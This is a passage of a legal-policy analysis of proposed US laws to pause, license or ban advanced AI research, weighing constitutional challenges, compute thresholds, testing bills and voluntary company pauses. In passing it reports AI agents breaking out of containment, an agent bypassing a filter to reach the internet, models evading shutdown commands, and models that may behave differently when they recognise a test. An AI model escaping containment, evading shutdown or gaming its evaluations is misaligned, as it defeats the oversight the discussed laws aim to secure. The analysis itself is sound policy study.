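Governments have good reason to ask developers for information when the danger is uncertain, because the information can provide the evidence needed to justify a stronger restriction. Justice Stevens thought air monitoring could serve a similar purpose in the Benzene case. If reports from several developers showed that break-ins became more common with each generation of models despite better containment, Congress or an agency would have a much stronger case for limiting the research.

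The present rules may not produce that evidence. California doesn't require incident reports to include how many times a developer ran its models, so officials could count the accidents but not calculate their rate. Anthropic's review in July was informative partly because it gave both numbers. Companies may also share less if they expect punishment. Amazon reportedly told the government about a jailbreak, and within days a company it had invested in lost its best product for more than two weeks. That might discourage other partners from reporting flaws. On the other hand, Anthropic might never have promised to report malicious activity without facing an export ban.

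Congress could make some of these promises legally binding. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate. Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, thinks 60 senators might support an AI bill, enough to end a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin sees signs that compulsory incident reports to Congress could win that many votes. Bills that would license, pause or ban advanced research would be much harder to pass.

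## Would a pause or ban on advanced AI research be justified?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would license, pause and ban advanced AI research, so it is a useful test of how far a government may go. Senator Sanders introduced it on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Someone could reasonably accept one part of the bill and reject another.

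### What the bill would do

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the pause would come first and would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adjust with extra training) such a system, or release one that wasn't already public. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

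Under the permit system that would follow, developers would have to send the department a plan before starting work and get its approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that they would also need a federal charter and have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

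The ban on superintelligence and its "precursor" traits would be permanent. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). A company could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology for destruction. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution.

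News reports differ on two details that would matter to anyone facing prosecution. The first is the threshold for the pause. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) describes 10^25 operations as "a hard computational ceiling", but under the House bill it is only a starting figure, which the new department's secretary would adjust every year.

The other detail is how capable a system must be to count as a superintelligence. The summary that Sanders and Casar published three weeks before introducing the bill included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, according to their later press release, which Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A model that only equalled people at everything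 would therefore have met the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover a system that could disempower humanity, however it performs on ordinary tasks.

### Could Congress pass it?

Congress could probably pass the bill under its power over interstate commerce, even for researchers who sell nothing. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid two Californians from using marijuana they had grown themselves or received for free, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. A university that trained a huge model and gave it away would affect the market for AI much more directly.

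The secretary's power to move the threshold looks more doubtful, since it would let an official change what counts as a crime. But the Court accepted something similar in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Congress had let the Attorney General ban a new drug for up to 18 months if this was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The justices held that the law gave him enough guidance. Courts would be most likely to uphold the secretary's power if Congress also stated which dangers the secretary should consider when moving the threshold.

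A company might demand payment for a model it had to destroy. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees. The cedars did their owners no harm, but they threatened nearby orchards, and the Court held that the state didn't have to pay for the lost trees. Congress could argue the same about a dangerous model. The company's best answer would be that its model had not yet harmed anybody, whereas the disease was visible on apple trees.

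### Is training a model speech?

A free-speech challenge would have a better chance. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, claims that restrictions on language models should face strict scrutiny. This claim has some merit because these models produce text, people have a right to read it, and developers make choices about what a model will and won't write. The Court has also protected the materials that speech depends on. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers, and a developer could argue that chips play the same role for language models.

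The main counter-argument is that training is conduct rather than speech, because chips perform arithmetic for weeks without anyone communicating. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close an adult bookshop where officials had found prostitution, although this also stopped it from selling books. The state was targeting prostitution rather than speech, and the bookseller could open another shop elsewhere, which an AI company under a national pause couldn't do.

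The pause resembles the bookshop case because Congress would be worried about break-ins and loss of control, regardless of what the model was trained to write. But it would also fall mainly on a few companies whose products largely consist of text, which makes it similar to the ink tax. Intermediate scrutiny, the test in the TikTok case, seems the most likely compromise.

Judges haven't settled whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model can produce almost any text, so its makers aren't expressing their own message in a particular answer. If he is right, the comparison with paper and ink is much weaker.

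Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. If they are right, Congress could use the bill, which targets systems, to stop a company from producing or sharing the weights of a forbidden model. There would still be a large gap, since a researcher could publish a method that made superintelligence much cheaper to train. Officials could close the gap by classifying such research, but Mark and Scher doubt that courts would allow this without an immediate threat to public safety.

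The ban on precursor traits is more vulnerable. These traits include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the capacity to deceive people. Both depend partly on what the model tells its user, so a court might decide that the law restricts speech based on its content. A rule about weapons would probably still survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a law that barred Americans from teaching terrorist groups even peaceful skills, such as how to petition the United Nations. A rule about deception is much harder to defend, because it would also cover models that can bluff at poker or write a convincing villain.

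### Would a developer know what was illegal?

A criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury. To apply it, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. Applying the bill's description of precursor traits, characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, would require a similar guess about a technology nobody has built.

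The list of traits is safer from a vagueness challenge than this general phrase, because testers can check whether a model gets around a shutdown command. The Court said in *Johnson* that a law may apply a "substantial risk" standard to a person's actual conduct. The number of training operations is an even clearer standard.

The definition of superintelligence lacks this precision. A model might beat the average adult at law, chemistry and translation but still lose to the best specialist in each, so Congress would have to specify which humans a model must outperform. It would also have to list the domains before anyone could tell whether a model outperformed humans in "most" of them. If the list had 100 domains, a developer could go to prison for a model that won in 51 but not for one that won in 50. The developer might not know whether a model had crossed that threshold until training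 was over.

Requiring recklessness would help, because people are normally reckless only if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. An engineer who honestly misjudged her model would not be convicted. But the requirement would give executives a reason to stop discussing danger in public, since prosecutors could use a chief executive's essay about the risk of losing control as evidence that he knew of it. An executive who had never mentioned the risk could plead ignorance. Congress could reduce this problem by barring the use of safety reports as evidence in criminal trials.

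### What the threshold would stop

By June 2025 the research group Epoch had counted more than 30 models at roughly the scale of GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twice the bill's starting threshold. The pause would therefore stop companies from training models that use half as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023.

A pause or ban that applied to training runs above 10^25 operations would also affect more than the largest companies. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 7 million hours to reach that total, and a company can divide those hours among thousands of chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise.

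A fixed threshold would miss more and more capable models, because developers keep getting the same performance from less computing. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take an eighth of that in two years, and the pause would no longer cover it. This is a good reason to let the secretary lower the threshold, but evidence that models of this size were harmless would be an equally good reason to raise it.

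The sponsors' own evidence shows that the pause's computing threshold only loosely matches the danger. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the creation of new viruses with AI as a sign that AI could produce biological weapons. In 2025, researchers in California used AI models to design new viruses, which infected only bacteria. The more heavily trained of those models took only about 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold, so the pause would not have covered it. The permanent ban might have, if the model could help design a weapon.

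The office's other main evidence is the summer's break-ins, which support restrictions on models able to carry out such attacks. Much of that evidence comes from the companies' most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A higher threshold would still cover models like these but exempt dozens of smaller ones with no similar record. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the government could defend this narrower pause more easily.

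The pause is also stricter than its purpose requires. A ban on modifying a covered system could stop a company from training a released model to resist a newly discovered jailbreak. The pause also has no deadline. Government departments are rarely fully staffed, and a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by nominating nobody to run the department. Supporters would reply that companies would have an incentive to wait out a deadline. Congress could address both problems by allowing safety fixes and ending the pause after, say, 18 months unless it voted to continue.

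Casar told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." That is true of the pause, which leaves released systems available. The permanent ban, however, covers possession of any system with a precursor trait, and some models on sale probably already have one, such as the ability to break into computers or speed up AI research. Read literally, the ban would make their owners criminals. It would not be proportionate without exemptions for existing systems or a higher threshold for each trait.

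### Arguments for stopping

Casar argues that AI should be treated like other industries. He said that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. The comparison is fair, but it supports tests and permits much better than it supports a ban, because food truck inspectors know which bacteria they are looking for.

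The sponsors also want to hold companies to their word. Sanders's office points out that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop developing systems they couldn't make safe, and that Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. It says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. The companies can hardly object in principle to a rule they once proposed for themselves. However, their promises depended on what a model could do and whether its safeguards were good enough, while the bill's pause depends on how much computing went into the model. The promises are therefore a better argument for a law based on capabilities and safeguards.

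*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and three co-authors, proposes forbidding superintelligence for 20 years because nobody knows how to control it. That argument would hold even if every company were careful. The paper would also prohibit AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its environment. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", but on Miotti's view the winner would be unable to control it.

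Critics usually reply that people learn to control a technology by building it, as they did with aircraft. Miotti could answer that researchers can study control in weaker models, where mistakes are survivable. That is persuasive as long as weaker models fail in the same ways as stronger ones, which nobody can confirm without building the stronger ones. Twenty years is also a long time to forgo a technology whose danger people dispute.

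In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a ban in a private member's bill that ControlAI drafted, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. He presents superintelligence as a threat to national sovereignty, calling it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". This argument is an effective way to interest people who care little about philosophy, but a British ban would not remove the threat, since a system built in California could seize British infrastructure just as easily. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support. Sobel's bill may matter most as a model for other countries, and ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

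The employees who endorsed the American bill may have seen models that the public hasn't, so their views deserve some weight. But they are a small, self-selected group, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues would disagree. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times. His statement supports stopping now, but it doesn't go as far as the bill's permanent prohibition.

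### Arguments against it

Critics say that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it. This is a strong objection to the present wording, but legislators could largely avoid it by prohibiting particular abilities above a measured level instead of comparing AI with humans. Some campaigners would rather stop at the current level of capability, which at least gives testers an existing model to compare others with. Legislators would then have to justify a far stricter rule than a ban on superintelligence.

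The objection about rivals abroad is harder to answer. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and Congress pauses them for twelve. If foreign companies keep up their pace, they finish four months ahead. The pause might slow them too, because they learn from American models and many depend on American-designed chips, whose export the bill would restrict. But the pause would begin before any other country had agreed to stop. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

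*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and stop the most dangerous research. Because the two governments don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what they were used for. Scher thinks this would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but warns that better training methods could undermine it. He also accepts that the United States would give up its lead and that the political will is missing. Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so for now an American pause would probably be unilateral, and rivals might ignore it.

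A third objection is that people would die because a pause delayed new medicines. Casar himself spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". The pause would not cover many specialised scientific models, since they need comparatively little computing. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. But general models are also used in research, so pausing them could still leave a patient waiting two more years for treatment. This is a reason to keep any pause short, though it isn't decisive for someone who thinks the research might kill the same patient.

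Opponents also argue that existing law is enough. Lawsuits can deal with ordinary harms but not catastrophes. That gap justifies some new law, but it doesn't justify this one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants enforceable limits on AI, praised the sponsors but said "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Testing, audits and switches

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme within 90 days to test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to supply details such as how they trained a model. Nobody could deploy a covered system commercially without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a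 day, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

The bill appears to require developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them, so a company could still release a model that did badly unless Congress acted on the result. The minimum fine of $1 million is also small for the largest companies. One with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day and might treat the fine as a cost of doing business. But the bill would produce the evidence needed for a stronger law, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50.

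Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, go further with their FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Trahan said that "it doesn't work on the voluntary system". Their discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), had already put frontier AI first. The FRONTIER Act was redrafted in November 2026. How severely such a law restricts research depends on what officials must prove before they step in. The power would hardly ever apply if they had to show that a catastrophe was likely, but it would amount to a licence if a mere possibility were enough.

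The AI Kill Switch Act, also from members of both parties, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The requirement is hard to object to, since a developer that can't turn off its own model has lost control of it by almost any definition. But a switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the July attack, but didn't because nobody there had noticed the attack.

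### Triggers and expiry dates

Another design would restrict research only when a model reaches a measured level of ability. To prevent more break-ins, for example, Congress could require independent testers to run each new model thousands of times in a sealed environment, at several stages of training. If the model broke out more often than the law allowed, the developer would have to stop training larger models until it improved containment. The restriction would end after a year unless the testers found the problem again.

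If a model has no break-outs in n independent runs, testers can be about 95% confident that its true break-out rate is below 3/n. They would need 3,000 runs without a break-out to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 70,000 to show that it is below the one in 23,500 that Anthropic found in its own records. That many runs is feasible for a computer program, though it would be impractical for a drug trial. But the formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is false if agents share their discoveries, and that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, which may be false if it recognises the test.

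This design handles specific threats much better than unspecified ones, because somebody has to name an ability before anyone can test for it. It will therefore seem too weak to someone who fears a danger that nobody has imagined. Adding a rule about scale may address this concern. A training run much larger than any before it would require notice and extra tests, even if nobody could say what might go wrong. That would slow the research without stopping it. Justifying a full pause would then require evidence that the tests had failed or that containment was falling behind.

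Congress has authorized temporary bans before. Under the power the Court upheld in *Touby*, the Attorney General could ban a new drug for a year and extend the ban once by six months while officials gathered evidence for a permanent decision. An expiry date on an AI pause would likewise require the government to produce evidence to extend it. Officials might still learn nothing from the pause, so Congress should also specify what the developer and the testers must find out while it lasts.

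### Pauses that companies choose

Companies can halt research much faster than Congress can. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, it stopped other training and testing that gave its most capable models access to tools, after an agent bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, so they are evidence that voluntary restraint can be real.

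But the company decided when to stop, what to include and when the danger had passed. A company's promise to pause can also lapse in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

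Suppose two companies would each gain $3 billion if both paused AI research, because they would avoid an accident that damaged the whole industry. If only one paused, it would lose $5 billion and the other would gain $5 billion. If neither paused, neither would gain anything. Each company does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. Real companies care about more than money, and an executive who thinks the accident could kill everyone might pause alone. But he would have to persuade his investors, and his competitor might hire his engineers.

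In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes that AI companies coordinate how fast they move, admit outside evaluators, and seek agreement between governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. But it couldn't coordinate alone, and an agreement with competitors might break antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down American engineers' rule against competing on price, and rejected the argument that competition would produce unsafe buildings. Courts could likewise strike down an agreement among AI companies to delay their products unless Congress granted an exemption. So even a voluntary pause may need legislation to be industry-wide.

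### After the November elections

The Democrats' victory on 3 November has made the bills more prominent, but they have not advanced. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, said the next day that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda from day one. In early November, H.R. 10538 was with the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and S. 5493 was with the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Senate committee has also had S. 2938 since September 2025.

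Bills that haven't become law lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the committees, but they will still face a Senate filibuster and a president who rejects compulsory licensing. The elections also didn't show that voters want the research to stop. According to Landes, about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres passed with restrictions, mostly because residents worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.
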